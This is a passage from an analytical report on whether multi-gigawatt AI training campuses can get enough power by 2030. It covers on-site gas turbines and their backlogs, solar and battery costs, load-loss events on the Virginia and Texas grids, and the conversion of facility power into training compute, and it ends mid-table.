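These campuses show that a company can bring more than 1 GW to one site, in under two years of construction, by either route. They are weaker evidence that the next ten can do the same, because developers started with the best locations. Once one campus has used a substation's several hundred spare megawatts, later campuses can't use them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* notes that the most compute-intensive sites are going to the Midwest and the South, where power is easier to get.

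Failed projects also tend to be missing from the record. Epoch AI adds a planned data center only when construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, so it leaves out projects whose developers gave up after waiting two years for a grid connection or failing to get a gas turbine. The success rate among tracked campuses is therefore much higher than among all the campuses companies have tried to build, and the median construction time excludes the slowest cases.

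The table separates grid supply from on-site supply for the campuses where the main source is known. The IT power figures are Epoch AI's estimates for late November 2026.

| Campus | IT power (MW) | From the grid | Made on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | connected to TVA in late November 2026; more than 100 MW approved, almost 1 GW claimed by Musk | gas turbines from the start; 1.2 GW permanent plant permitted |
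| New Carlisle | 1,037 | main supply | none reported as a main source |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | part of the supply, amount not published | gas turbines; initial permit for 360 MW |
| Meta Hyperion | under construction | planned main supply, with about 2.3 GW of new Entergy gas plants | none planned as a main source |
| Stargate Shackelford | under construction | none planned as a main source | gas microgrid for about 2 GW |
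| Stargate New Mexico | under construction | none planned as a main source | 2.45 GW of gas fuel cells |
| Stargate Michigan | under construction | all of it, from the utility DTE | batteries only |

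## Cost and engineering studies of on-site power plants

Colossus 2 could open long before its grid connection because SpaceX brought its own gas turbines, and more than half of Stargate's planned capacity depends on similar arrangements. A developer that can't wait for the grid can choose among large gas turbines, smaller turbines and engines, fuel cells, solar farms with batteries, and new nuclear reactors. Most of these are affordable for a company already buying a gigawatt of AI chips, but getting several gigawatts of them delivered by 2030 is harder.

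### The options

The costs below are round numbers assumed for this section's calculations, not manufacturers' quotes. They are per kilowatt of nameplate capacity and exclude fuel.

| Plant | Assumed cost ($ per kW) | Lead time | Several GW at one site by 2030? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines, combined cycle | 2,500 | years of waiting, then construction | mainly for buyers who already hold delivery slots |
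| Small gas turbines and engines | 2,000 | months if rented, longer for big orders | yes, probably from several manufacturers |
| Fuel cells | 3,500 | months for small orders | possible, but untested at this size |
| Solar with batteries | 1,100, plus 200 per kWh of storage | about two years | only as a supplement to gas |
| New nuclear | 13,000 or more | 2030s | no |

Large combined-cycle plants burn about a third less gas per megawatt-hour than simple-cycle turbines, so they are the usual choice for year-round power. Small turbines and engines are less efficient but can be delivered sooner. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky 2026) cites the first Memphis site, where xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. According to CSIS, xAI used rented generators small enough to move by road, which cost far more per unit of electricity than a large combined-cycle plant.

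Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, so they emit much less nitrogen oxide. TBPN Digest (2026), a summary of a discussion by the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that they cost more per unit than turbines. The 2.45 GW of fuel cells planned for Stargate's New Mexico campus will be the first real test of whether anyone can install them at this scale.

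New reactors will come too late to power a multi-gigawatt campus by 2030. The two most recent large American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion for about 2.2 GW. Smaller designs may be cheaper, but Kairos Power aims to start its first commercial reactor in 2030 and add others through 2035, and Amazon and X-energy plan to build at least 5 GW by 2039. Even if every schedule holds, these projects will supply hundreds of megawatts by 2030, spread across several sites.

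### Spare units

A campus without a grid connection needs its own spare generating units to keep running when one breaks down, whereas a campus on the grid can rely on hundreds of other power plants.

Suppose a campus needs 1 GW and buys 50 MW turbines, each of which is broken 5% of the time, independently of the others. It needs 20 running. If it owns $n$ turbines, it falls short whenever more than $n - 20$ are broken, and the probability of that is

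$$\sum_{k=n-19}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{\,n-k}.$$

| Turbines owned | Nameplate capacity (GW) | Margin over 1 GW | Hours a year short of full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.00 | 0% | 5,620 |
| 22 | 1.10 | 10% | 831 |
| 24 | 1.20 | 20% | 52 |
| 25 | 1.25 | 25% | 11 |
| 27 | 1.35 | 35% | 0.3 |

PJM's reliability standard is equivalent to 0.35 to 0.38 hours of shortfall a year, and the campus needs 27 turbines to match it. A grid that served PJM's demand with the same turbines would need about 3,560 of them to keep 3,330 running, a margin of 7%, because the number broken at any moment varies little with so many units. PJM's actual margin is higher, at 20.4%, because its demand swings with the weather, its fleet includes wind and solar, and its gas plants tend to fail together in the cold.

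The campus would face the same problem in cold weather. The calculation assumes that turbines break down independently, but one frozen pipeline could stop all 27 at once. The calculation also leaves out planned maintenance. If each turbine needs two weeks of maintenance a year, roughly one will be out of service at any time, so the campus should buy a 28th.

Large turbines need many more spares. With 500 MW units and the same 5% outage rate, a 1 GW campus needs two units running but must own five (2.5 GW) to reach the grid's standard. A 5 GW campus needs fewer spares relative to its size because it has ten units running, and owning 15 (7.5 GW) brings the shortfall to about half an hour a year.

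A training campus may not need to meet the grid's reliability standard, though. With 24 turbines, its power plant falls short of demand for 52 hours a year, but usually by only one turbine, so the lost energy equals about three hours of full output. If the campus can slow its computers when a turbine fails, it can save the cost of three turbines.

The campus could also use a modest grid connection in place of spare turbines. In PJM, 350 MW of firm service would replace the seven spares and cost about $39 million a year in capacity charges at the 2028/29 price, plus transmission charges. Seven turbines would cost $700 million at $2,000 per kilowatt. This explains the appeal of the co-location services that FERC ordered PJM to offer, and of grid connections like the one SpaceX arranged after building its own plant.

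### Solar, batteries and gas

Developers can build solar farms quickly and without a gas pipeline. *Fast, Scalable, Clean, and Cheap Enough* (Baranko et al., 2024) argues for running AI data centers on off-grid solar microgrids, which are small power systems that combine solar with storage and backup. Whether these microgrids are cheap enough depends on what the developer's alternatives cost.

For the same constant load of 1 GW, 4.5 GW of solar generates enough energy over a year, and battery losses raise the requirement to about 5 GW. Sixteen hours of storage, or 16 GWh, can power the campus through a long night. This is enough on ordinary sunny days, but in a dark winter week when the panels average 10% of their capacity, they supply 0.5 GW, half the load, and the batteries run out after 32 hours. To keep running through such a week, the campus needs either far more panels or a full set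 of gas turbines that stands idle most of the time.

The table compares 27 small turbines alone with the same turbines plus solar and batteries. It assumes that fuel costs $40 per MWh, that gas supplies 20% of the energy in the mixed system, and that each dollar of capital costs 10 cents a year. It leaves out maintenance and tax credits.

| System for 1 GW | Capital ($ billion) | Yearly capital charge ($ million) | Yearly fuel ($ million) | Cost per MWh |
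|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas only | 2.7 | 270 | 350 | $71 |
| Solar, batteries and gas | 11.4 | 1,140 | 70 | $138 |

The two systems are about equally reliable, since both can run on gas alone, but the mixed one costs almost twice as much. It needs another $8.7 billion of equipment and saves $280 million of gas a year. Solar without batteries comes closer to paying for itself. On these assumptions, 1 GW of panels costs $110 million a year and saves $77 million of gas. Higher gas prices, tax credits or cheaper batteries would narrow the gap, but the campus would still need turbines for cloudy weeks.

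The extra $590 million a year is only about 17% of the yearly cost of the chips, so a developer in a hurry might accept it if the solar farm were ready sooner than the alternatives. The farm would also have to be ready sooner than the turbines that back it up. A 5 GW campus would need 25 GW of panels, more than half of what developers planned to add nationwide in 2026, on about 150,000 acres. Solar can make a gas supply last longer at a campus of that size, but it is unlikely to be the main source of power by 2030.

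### Turbine backlogs

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. Asianet Newsable's *GE Vernova To Acquire Trench Group For $9B, Raises 2026 Guidance* reports that GE Vernova expected to end 2026 with at least 130 GW of gas equipment under contract. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* reports that the company expects at least 150 GW by the end of 2027. At least 90 GW of that would be firm orders, and most of the rest would be reservations for later production slots.

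The company plans to raise its output to 30 GW a year by 2030, so 150 GW is five years of production at that rate. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, said that reaching 150 GW would effectively mean the company was sold out through 2032. In December 2026 it was selling slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032. A developer who ordered a turbine then would receive it in 2030 at the earliest and would still have to install it.

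Siemens Energy reports its backlog in euros, which makes it harder to convert into a number of turbines. The total backlog, which includes grid equipment and wind turbines, reached €164 billion in September 2026, up from €138 billion a year earlier (RTTNews' *Siemens Energy Gains On Strong Q4, Positive Outlook, Dividend Hike* (2026)). Orders at its gas division rose 45.9% to €32.8 billion during the year, according to *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı*, a report on a Turkish investment site. The report also mentions growing payments from customers to reserve production capacity.

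*Siemens Energy-Aktie* (2026), published by a German investor site, says buyers of large turbines often wait around two years. That is hard to reconcile with GE Vernova's slots for 2030 and beyond, or with the waits of up to seven years that Cleanview reported. The shorter figure may describe customers who reserved early. Strazik's account is the better guide for a new buyer because it concerns the slots now on sale, although he has an interest in making his product look scarce.

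Mitsubishi said in 2025 that it would double its turbine production over two years. GE Vernova expects to install about 80% of the equipment for its own expansion by the end of 2027, but new machines take another six to 12 months to reach their planned output. Much of the additional production will therefore arrive in 2029 and 2030, and customers have already claimed most of it.

Developers can also buy from smaller suppliers. TBPN Digest cites a SemiAnalysis count of at least 12 manufacturers with orders above 400 MW for gas power at American data centers. One is South Korea's Doosan, which is supplying about 2 GW to xAI. But designing a new turbine takes seven to ten years, so these companies can help only because they began long before the AI boom, and a manufacturer that starts now will not be ready by 2030.

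GE Vernova has contracted to supply just under 8 GW of generating capacity to a single Ohio site for SoftBank, a Stargate backer, which is enough to change the outlook for on-site power. It has collected more than half of the contract's value. If the plant used 500 MW units with a 5% outage rate, it could support about 5.5 GW of firm load without the grid. But shipments will not increase much until 2028 and 2029, so the last units could easily start after 2030. Strazik said the project was on track but declined to discuss SoftBank's finances.

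### Gas supply and air permits

A 5 GW campus that made all its own power from gas would burn roughly 0.75 to 1.2 billion cubic feet a day, depending on the type of turbine. That is about 1% of American production, but a large interstate pipeline often carries only one or two billion cubic feet a day. A site next to several pipelines with spare capacity might need only a short connecting line. Elsewhere the developer needs a major new pipeline, which can face the same opposition as a power line, as with the blocked route in New Mexico.

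The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* estimates that the gas-fired power needed for AI would require a 10% to 20% increase in national gas production. New export terminals will need a similar amount of additional gas over the same period. The think tank considers this technically feasible and sees institutions and regulation as the main obstacles. IFP, another think tank, lists the growth in gas production since the shale boom among the country's advantages in building reliable power supplies. Higher national production does not guarantee gas at a given site on the coldest night of the year. A campus can buy firm transportation rights or keep oil on site for turbines that can burn it, but both options add to the cost.

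Air permits limit which fuels a campus can use and for how long. Title V of the Clean Air Act places major permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI calculates that gigawatt-scale diesel generators could reach that threshold within a few hours, which explains why data centers keep diesel for emergencies. Gas is much cleaner, but a 1 GW gas plant that runs all year with modern controls still emits several hundred tons of nitrogen oxides. Federal law allows regulators up to a year to decide on a complete application for a major new source. Abilene received its first permit in six days, so the choice of state and permit type can save a developer many months.

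Neighbors' objections may become harder to overcome as more of these plants are built. Ostrovsky cites University of Tennessee researchers who found higher nitrogen dioxide levels near xAI's first Memphis site after the turbines arrived. Even Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, has questioned whether some installations are a sensible way to make electricity, given their noise and pollution, according to dpa's *Extremer Gewinnsprung bei Siemens Energy*.

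### Can developers pay their way out?

In December 2025, Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and two colleagues at Epoch AI asked whether almost everyone was wrong about America's AI power problem. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* sums up their answer as "power is less of a bottleneck than you think". The argument, which Ostrovsky restated in July 2026, is that energy costs little compared with AI hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably also pay for power, even if getting it quickly is expensive. It also holds that suppliers will expand if enough customers are willing to pay.

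The prices support the first part of this argument. Epoch AI estimated a cost of $32 billion for construction and computing equipment at the 1.2 GW Abilene site, or about $27 billion per gigawatt. The 27 small turbines in the earlier example cost $2.7 billion, a tenth of that per-gigawatt figure. The turbines and their fuel cost about $620 million a year, compared with $3.5 billion for the chips.

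Idle chips would cost the same campus about $290 million a month, so a developer could pay double for the turbines, an extra $2.7 billion, and still save money if the turbines arrived more than nine months sooner. This somewhat overstates the benefit, because a company that expects its power to be late can also order its chips later. It would then lose revenue and fall behind competitors instead of paying for idle chips, and those losses are harder to estimate.

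The second part is weaker for a 2030 deadline. GE Vernova's new contracts cost 10% to 20% more than at the end of the previous year, yet the slots on offer still start in 2030. High prices eventually bring more supply, as the manufacturers' expansion plans show, but until the new production arrives, a higher bid mostly changes who gets a turbine. One rich developer can buy a slot from a utility or a rival, but if ten bid for the same slots, they will raise the price and leave most of the dates unchanged.

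A displaced utility may also have to delay a plant that would have served the grid, so supplying one campus can worsen the regional shortage for others. SoftBank's single 8 GW order is more than a quarter of what GE Vernova hopes to produce in a year by 2030 for all its customers worldwide.

The willingness-to-pay argument is therefore strong for a single developer but much weaker for the whole industry. Cost studies have the same limitation because they assume a developer could order a plant today and receive it on the usual schedule. They can't predict delivery dates when every developer needs the same turbines, transformers and construction crews. Order books and deposits are better evidence of delivery dates, and they indicate an advantage for developers who committed by about 2025.

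### Meitner and Paducah

Google and the energy developer Intersect are building wind farms, solar panels, batteries and gas plants totaling over 1 GW at the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle to supply a new data center (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle*). How much of that capacity is firm depends on the mix. If 1 GW were split equally among the four sources, it would count as only about 400 MW under PJM's ratings for 2029/30. The ratings would differ in Texas, but the firm supply would still be well below the total capacity. The project has launched and its computers have a wealthy owner, but it is probably too small to power a multi-gigawatt training campus without a large expansion.

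The proposal for Paducah, Kentucky, is much bigger and less certain. In July 2026, a coalition led by Brookfield and NextEra announced plans for a $100 billion AI campus on Department of Energy land, with 4.6 GW of dedicated generation (Patel, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*). At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, $100 billion would buy a campus of about 3.7 GW, if that sum includes the computers. A 4.6 GW plant would then exceed the campus's demand by roughly 23%, a small margin for large gas turbines without grid backup.

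The Paducah campus would be among the largest in the country if the coalition built it on time, but an announced plan is weaker evidence that this will happen than a turbine order with half the price paid. Unless the developers had secured most of their generating equipment by the time of the announcement, they will have great difficulty running several gigawatts there by the end of 2030.

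## Disturbance records: how the grid copes with very large loads

A campus with enough firm power can still endanger the grid if its demand disappears or swings within seconds. In July 2026, data centers drawing about 3,800 MW disconnected from the Virginia grid almost at once after a routine fault. The grid kept running, even though that is more than any existing campus uses. A similar loss in Texas could be much more dangerous.

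### Frequency, voltage and the largest loss

In North America, operators keep each grid's generators synchronized at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If a large customer suddenly disconnects, the surplus power speeds up the generators and the frequency rises. The generators' heavy rotors slow this rise, which gives control systems a few seconds to reduce output. If the frequency rises too far, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment. If many disconnect at once, the surplus becomes a shortage, which may cause a blackout.

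Frequency is almost the same across a whole grid, but voltage varies from place to place. A short circuit, or fault, pulls down the voltage for miles around until switches isolate the damaged line, usually within about a tenth of a second. Engineers say that equipment "rides through" the dip if it stays connected. A large load that disconnects causes the opposite problem, because voltage rises when less power flows through the lines.

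Operators can't predict what will fail next, so they run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any single large component. The largest has usually been a power plant. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a review of a 2024 incident in Virginia, notes that planners have historically prepared for big losses of generation but not for equally big losses of demand.

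### The July 2024 event in Northern Virginia

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Most faults are brief, so automatic switches reconnect a line after a moment in case the fault has cleared. This one was permanent, and the repeated attempts produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal. The utility's protection worked correctly every time.

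About 1,500 MW of load disconnected from the grid, all of it at data centers. According to NERC, the data centers' own controls switched it to backup power. The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which raise voltage. Neither the frequency rise nor the voltage rise threatened the grid.

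The load stayed off the grid because of how data centers protect their computers. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over when the voltage dips. Battery versions usually return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, but versions with a flywheel and diesel engine typically need someone to switch them back. Some data centers also move to backup power after three dips within about a minute, and stay on it until staff reconnect them. In Virginia, when the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW dropped off the grid and did not return for hours.

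Much of the loss therefore occurred because nobody had coordinated the line's repeated reconnection attempts with the data centers' counters. Different settings on either side might have prevented most of it. NERC also warned about reconnection, because a gigawatt of load returning all at once can disturb the grid as much as its loss.

### Larger events since

PJM reports a second loss of about 1,500 MW in Dominion's zone on February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. That morning, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power, which raised the voltage, and the high voltage then caused another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The fall was slightly smaller than the two drops combined, perhaps because some load returned between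 them. Operators cut generation and restored the balance within nine minutes, compared with the 30 that NERC allows.

The second wave shows that a campus must ride through high voltage as well as low voltage, because if half of it disconnects, the voltage rises for the half still connected.

The Eastern grid is large enough to absorb large losses of demand with little change in frequency, but the Texas grid is much smaller. *ERCOT Perspective on Large Load Modeling Needs* (Conto, 2025) reports that faults near Odessa, Texas, cut demand by about 1,600 MW in December 2022, mostly at sites other than data centers, and that the frequency reached 60.235 Hz. The rise was five times as large as the one after a similar loss in Virginia in 2024, and it would have been larger if two generators had not also tripped.

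Texas has recorded many smaller events since then. ERCOT (2025) counted 24 in areas with many large electronic loads, all involving cryptocurrency mines. The largest such loss ERCOT had observed by mid-2025 was 432 MW, out of roughly 800 MW running at the time.

### How much load Texas can lose at once

ERCOT's 2025 work put the limit at about 2,600 MW. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) explains that engineers started from the grid as it was at 2:47 a.m. on March 12, 2024, when power plants had very little room to reduce output quickly. This was the most limiting case they had found in their records. Hours with the fewest heavy rotors spinning were less dangerous because wind and solar farms are usually running then and can cut their output. The engineers assumed that the lost load would not return, and they left out plants built since then.

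These assumptions make the limit cautious. A rough check supports its size, though. Scaling up the Odessa event in proportion, after subtracting the 112 MW of generation that also tripped, gives

$$60 + 0.235 \times \frac{2{,}600}{1{,}600 - 112} \approx 60.4\ \text{Hz}.$$

ERCOT has since raised the limit to 3,200 MW. It had been extending the study to more recent conditions, and part of the increase may be due to new batteries, which can absorb surplus power. *PGRR 122 Reliability Performance Criteria for Loss of Load* (Huang, June 2026) sets out ERCOT's proposal to make 3,200 MW a formal planning criterion.

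Approved projects could already exceed it. ERCOT simulated severe faults at 147 points on the network, with about 20 GW of large loads running at their approved maximum. Cheng (2026), in *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads*, reports that four groups of loads could each lose between 5.4 and 6.0 GW from a single fault. The groups must overlap, since their capacities add up to about 25 GW, more than the total simulated. No group was actually drawing more than 3,200 MW at the time. In *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026), ERCOT warned that it might have to impose operating limits on any group that exceeded that level.

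The simulations probably overstate the danger somewhat. Few campuses run at their approved maximum, and planners often assume the worst about equipment they know little about. For an earlier study, ERCOT (2025) assumed that loads disconnect permanently if voltage falls to 70% of normal for 20 milliseconds. Every fault in the 2024 Virginia event was deeper and longer than that, yet most of the lasting loss came only at the third fault. But the small losses recorded in Texas are weak evidence of safety, because the state had not recently had a severe fault where it would affect many large electronic loads.

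### Connecting a 3 or 5 GW campus

A campus can be disconnected from the grid in two ways, each needing a different remedy. In the first, the line or transformer that feeds the campus fails. Springer (2024), in *PGRR Comments*, wrote that ERCOT's largest connection request in 2022 was for 1 GW, but that by late 2024 it was regularly receiving requests for 2 to 4 GW. If one connection served a project of that size, a single failure would disconnect the entire load.

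In Texas, ERCOT's *Large Load Additions at New or Modification of Existing Load Interconnection(s)* (2025) now limits this kind of loss to 1,000 MW per project when one line or transformer fails, or when two lines on the same towers fail. The rule covers projects submitted for study since June 2025, including those that share a connection with a power plant. A 3 GW campus therefore needs at least three blocks of load that can't fail together, and a 5 GW campus needs at least five. This requires more substations, transformers and land, and sometimes more lines.

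Separate connections don't prevent the second kind of loss, in which a fault elsewhere lowers the voltage at every block and the campus disconnects itself. Without ride-through capability, a 3 GW campus would leave only 200 MW of the 3,200 MW limit for other loads that the same fault might trip. A 5 GW campus would exceed the limit by 1,800 MW on its own.

Ride-through requires very little energy. To carry 5 GW through the longest fault in the 2024 event, the batteries would supply

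$$5{,}000\ \text{MW} \times 0.066\ \text{s} = 330\ \text{MJ} \approx 92\ \text{kWh},$$

roughly what one large electric car stores. The harder task is to make thousands of power supplies, cooling systems and relays tolerate the disturbance and return to the grid in a controlled way. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes that some sites need only new settings or software, while others need design changes that take years. A new campus can include the capability from the start, which should be easier than retrofitting it.

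Texas has made ride-through compulsory for new large computing loads, under a rule that Savalia says took effect on August 1, 2026. Most existing loads and those due to connect soon are exempt, so a new campus that complies may still have neighbors that don't. ERCOT's preliminary approach limits how much load those neighbors can lose in a fault, and subtracts from that limit any part of the compliant campus that the fault could directly disconnect. If that part were 900 MW, for example, the noncompliant loads nearby could lose only 2,300 MW.

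Huang reports that building more transmission would be ineffective in most of the cases ERCOT tested, as would paying plants to cut their output very quickly. Where no transmission project costing less than $200 million fixes a violation, ERCOT's proposal would let planners approve less load or let operators curtail it in real time. This curtailment could occur even when the region has plenty of power, so it would add to the cuts a flexible customer accepts during shortages.

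On-site plants can make sudden disconnections harder to manage. If a campus normally uses the output of a neighboring plant and then disconnects, that power surges onto the surrounding lines. ESIG's *Engaging with Large Loads* reports that ERCOT has lowered the permitted flow on some lines to leave room for this surge, which reduces how much nearby plants can generate. A campus that never connects to the grid avoids these rules but has to balance its own supply and demand.

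### NERC's alerts

NERC (2026) acknowledged that planning studies had not predicted the load losses it had observed. It issued an alert with recommendations in September 2025, and the responses showed that utilities and grid operators generally lacked adequate procedures for computing loads. It issued a stronger alert on May 4, 2026. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the stronger alert to losses and oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to react.

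The May alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators:

- collect detailed models of each facility, including its protection settings and how fast its demand can change
- study how much load a fault could remove and where the grid could become unstable
- review a facility again when it grows, changes its settings or switches to another use, such as AI training
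- test the facility before it enters service, if possible by raising and lowering the voltage 10% with the computers installed
- make sure that ordinary faults don't cut off customers with firm service, and work with data centers on ride-through
- install instruments that record how the facility behaves during faults
- set up direct communication with its operators

Recipients had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by August 3, but NERC could not penalize them for not taking the actions. On July 16, 2026, FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards by the end of the year. PJM expects ride-through requirements only in a later set, in 2027. A developer who orders electrical equipment before then may have to modify it.

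### Power swings from training

A training campus can also disturb the grid during normal operation. In each step of a typical run, the chips calculate and then exchange results. They draw much less power while waiting for the exchange, and because the chips are synchronized, the dips coincide across the whole cluster. A step may take around a second, so demand can fall and recover thousands of times an hour.

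The timing of these swings matters as well as their size. A generator's shaft twists slightly under load, and the twisting builds up if the load swings at one of the shaft's natural frequencies. Electranix (2025), an engineering firm working with ERCOT, studied this danger by simulating a 100 MW generator whose shaft resonates at 12 Hz. One test load jumped between 25 and 100 MW, with each jump taking 7.5 milliseconds, and another imitated the measured pattern of AI training.

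Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion*, confirm that the problem has occurred in the field as well as in simulations. In its work on large loads, ERCOT (2025) recorded an oscillation of about 50 MW at roughly 23 Hz, but its engineers could only speculate about the cause. At that time, no industry standard limited such oscillations, and the usual planning simulations could not reproduce them.

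Fast oscillations weaken with distance, so they pose the greatest risk to generators beside the campus, which is a drawback of building a training campus next to a nuclear or gas plant. Slower swings are harder for a small power system to absorb. A 600 MW swing is 0.6% of the roughly 100 GW that PJM was serving on the morning of the 2026 event, but 60% of the output of an isolated 1 GW plant.

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, considers ways to reduce power swings through software, the chips and the data center's electrical equipment, and favors combining them. To illustrate the possible drawbacks of each, suppose a hypothetical campus draws 1,000 MW while its chips calculate and 400 MW while they exchange results. The exchange takes a tenth of every one-second step, so the campus draws 940 MW on average.

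| Remedy | Remaining swing (MW) | Extra energy | Effect on training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software runs filler calculations during the exchange | near 0 | 6.4% | slower if filler delays real work |
| Chips hold their draw at 90% or more of the maximum | 100 | 5.3% | slower if limits on power changes delay the return to full speed |
| Batteries or capacitors absorb and return power | near 0 | about 0.6%, if storage loses 10% | none |

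The filler would waste 60 MW on average, or about $26 million a year at $50 per MWh. If it also slowed training by 1%, the lost chip time would cost another $35 million a year, based on the earlier estimate of $3.5 billion a year for the chips at a 1 GW campus. The filler is also software, so in an emergency, a crash that stops the training job may stop it too.

Storage avoids both problems but costs more to install. During each exchange, it would absorb 540 MW for a tenth of a second, only 15 kWh, then return it at 60 MW. The campus would pay mostly for equipment that can handle 540 MW, about $160 million at an assumed $300 per kilowatt. The equipment would also complete more than 30 million shallow cycles a year, which suits capacitors better than ordinary batteries.

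When a whole job stops, the campus needs more storage. Spreading a 700 MW drop in demand over five minutes would require batteries to absorb about 29 MWh. The 3.3 GWh of storage planned for Colossus 2 is over a hundred times that amount.

### Cost, delay and the missing test

These problems are unlikely to rule out a multi-gigawatt campus. Developers can divide the load among several connections, build in ride-through and smooth swings in demand. Even $160 million for storage is small compared with roughly $17.5 billion of chips per gigawatt. Delay is the greater risk. ERCOT now checks new large loads for stability every three months. To connect in the first quarter of 2027, a campus had to be ready for study by August 1, 2026, or wait for the next round.

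A campus in the Eastern grid would join a system that has already absorbed a loss of 3.8 GW, while in Texas the same loss would exceed ERCOT's limit. But the Virginia event is an imperfect precedent for a single campus of that size. At the end of November 2026, the largest campus had about 1.2 GW of IT power, so no campus of 3 GW or more has faced a major fault.

According to NERC, the 1,500 MW lost in 2024 came from data centers with several kinds of backup equipment that responded differently. A campus built quickly from one repeated design may have thousands of identical devices with identical settings, so a flaw that disconnects one building could disconnect them all. The tests NERC recommends can find many such flaws before the campus opens, but their 10% voltage change is far milder than the 60 to 75% drops that Virginia's data centers experienced.

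## Forecasting models: from gigawatts to training compute

Multi-gigawatt campuses matter to AI forecasters because of the computation they could do. Forecasters measure training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Converting gigawatts to FLOP is simple, but the result for a 5 GW campus varies almost eightfold with its chips and the length of the run.

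### Converting power into computation

The formula multiplies the number of chips by the speed at which they do useful work and by the length of the run:

$$C = \frac{P}{p} \times s \times u \times t$$

Here $C$ is the size of the training run in FLOP, $P$ is the campus's facility power, $p$ is the facility power per chip, $s$ is a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, $u$ is the utilization, and $t$ is the run's duration in seconds. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes into training, and it stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

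Meta's Llama 3.1 405B offers a check. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained it on 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days, and each chip can perform about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At peak speed, the chips would have performed about $10^{26}$ FLOP in that time. The run took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so utilization was about 40%. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which contains a forecast by EPRI and Epoch AI, says the run lasted 90 days, which would lower utilization to 32%. EPRI puts the usual range at 30 to 40%.

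For the H100, $p$ is 1,700 W. Using the chip's own 700 W would overstate the run's compute by a factor of 2.4. Epoch AI finds a similar gap across AI data centers, where the chips use about 40% of the power.

Epoch AI's main case in 2024 was a 5 GW campus training for about 300 days. It expected the chips of 2030 to be four times as efficient as the H100 and to train with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast as 16-bit ones. With the 40% utilization of the Llama run, the formula gives

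$$\frac{5 \times 10^9}{1{,}700} \times 4 \times (2 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.4 \times (2.6 \times 10^7) \approx 2.4 \times 10^{29}\ \text{FLOP},$$

close to Epoch AI's own figure of $2 \times 10^{29}$. That is about 10,000 times the computation behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

A 100-day run on the same campus, which is closer to normal practice, would reach only $8 \times 10^{28}$. EPRI lists GPT-4, Llama and xAI's Grok 3 at roughly 90 to 120 days, and the longest disclosed run among recent large models at 180. Elsewhere in its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI assumed runs of two to nine months, but considered runs longer than six months unlikely unless progress in hardware and software slowed. A developer who trains for too long is stuck with old chips and methods. If a run lasts more than about 14 or 15 months, a rival could start later with better ones and finish at the same time with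 a better model. The $2 \times 10^{29}$ figure is therefore near the most training compute that 5 GW could deliver by 2030.

Epoch AI's estimate that an on-trend run would need about 6 GW comes from scaling up Llama's 27 MW. The run would be 5,000 times larger, but better chips would cut the power by a factor of four, 8-bit numbers by two and a longer run by three:

$$27\ \text{MW} \times \frac{5{,}000}{4 \times 2 \times 3} \approx 5.6\ \text{GW}.$$

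The evidence that anyone would build a 5 GW campus was thin. Epoch AI relied largely on a media report that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering one that would open in 2028 and reach 5 GW by 2030. A year later, EPRI noted that Microsoft might have pulled out and that OpenAI was using the project's name, Stargate, for its multi-site program.

### The same campus with current chips

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the figures to repeat the calculation for Nvidia's GB200. A rack of 72 chips needs about 196 kW of facility power, or 2,720 W per chip, and each chip can perform $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. Per watt, the GB200 is about 1.6 times as fast as the H100. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has only recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin.

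The table keeps utilization at 40% and gives run size in units of $10^{28}$ FLOP. "2030 chips" are four times as efficient as the H100.

| Facility power (GW) | GB200 chips (millions) | GB200, 100 days | GB200, 300 days | 2030 chips, 100 days | 2030 chips, 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
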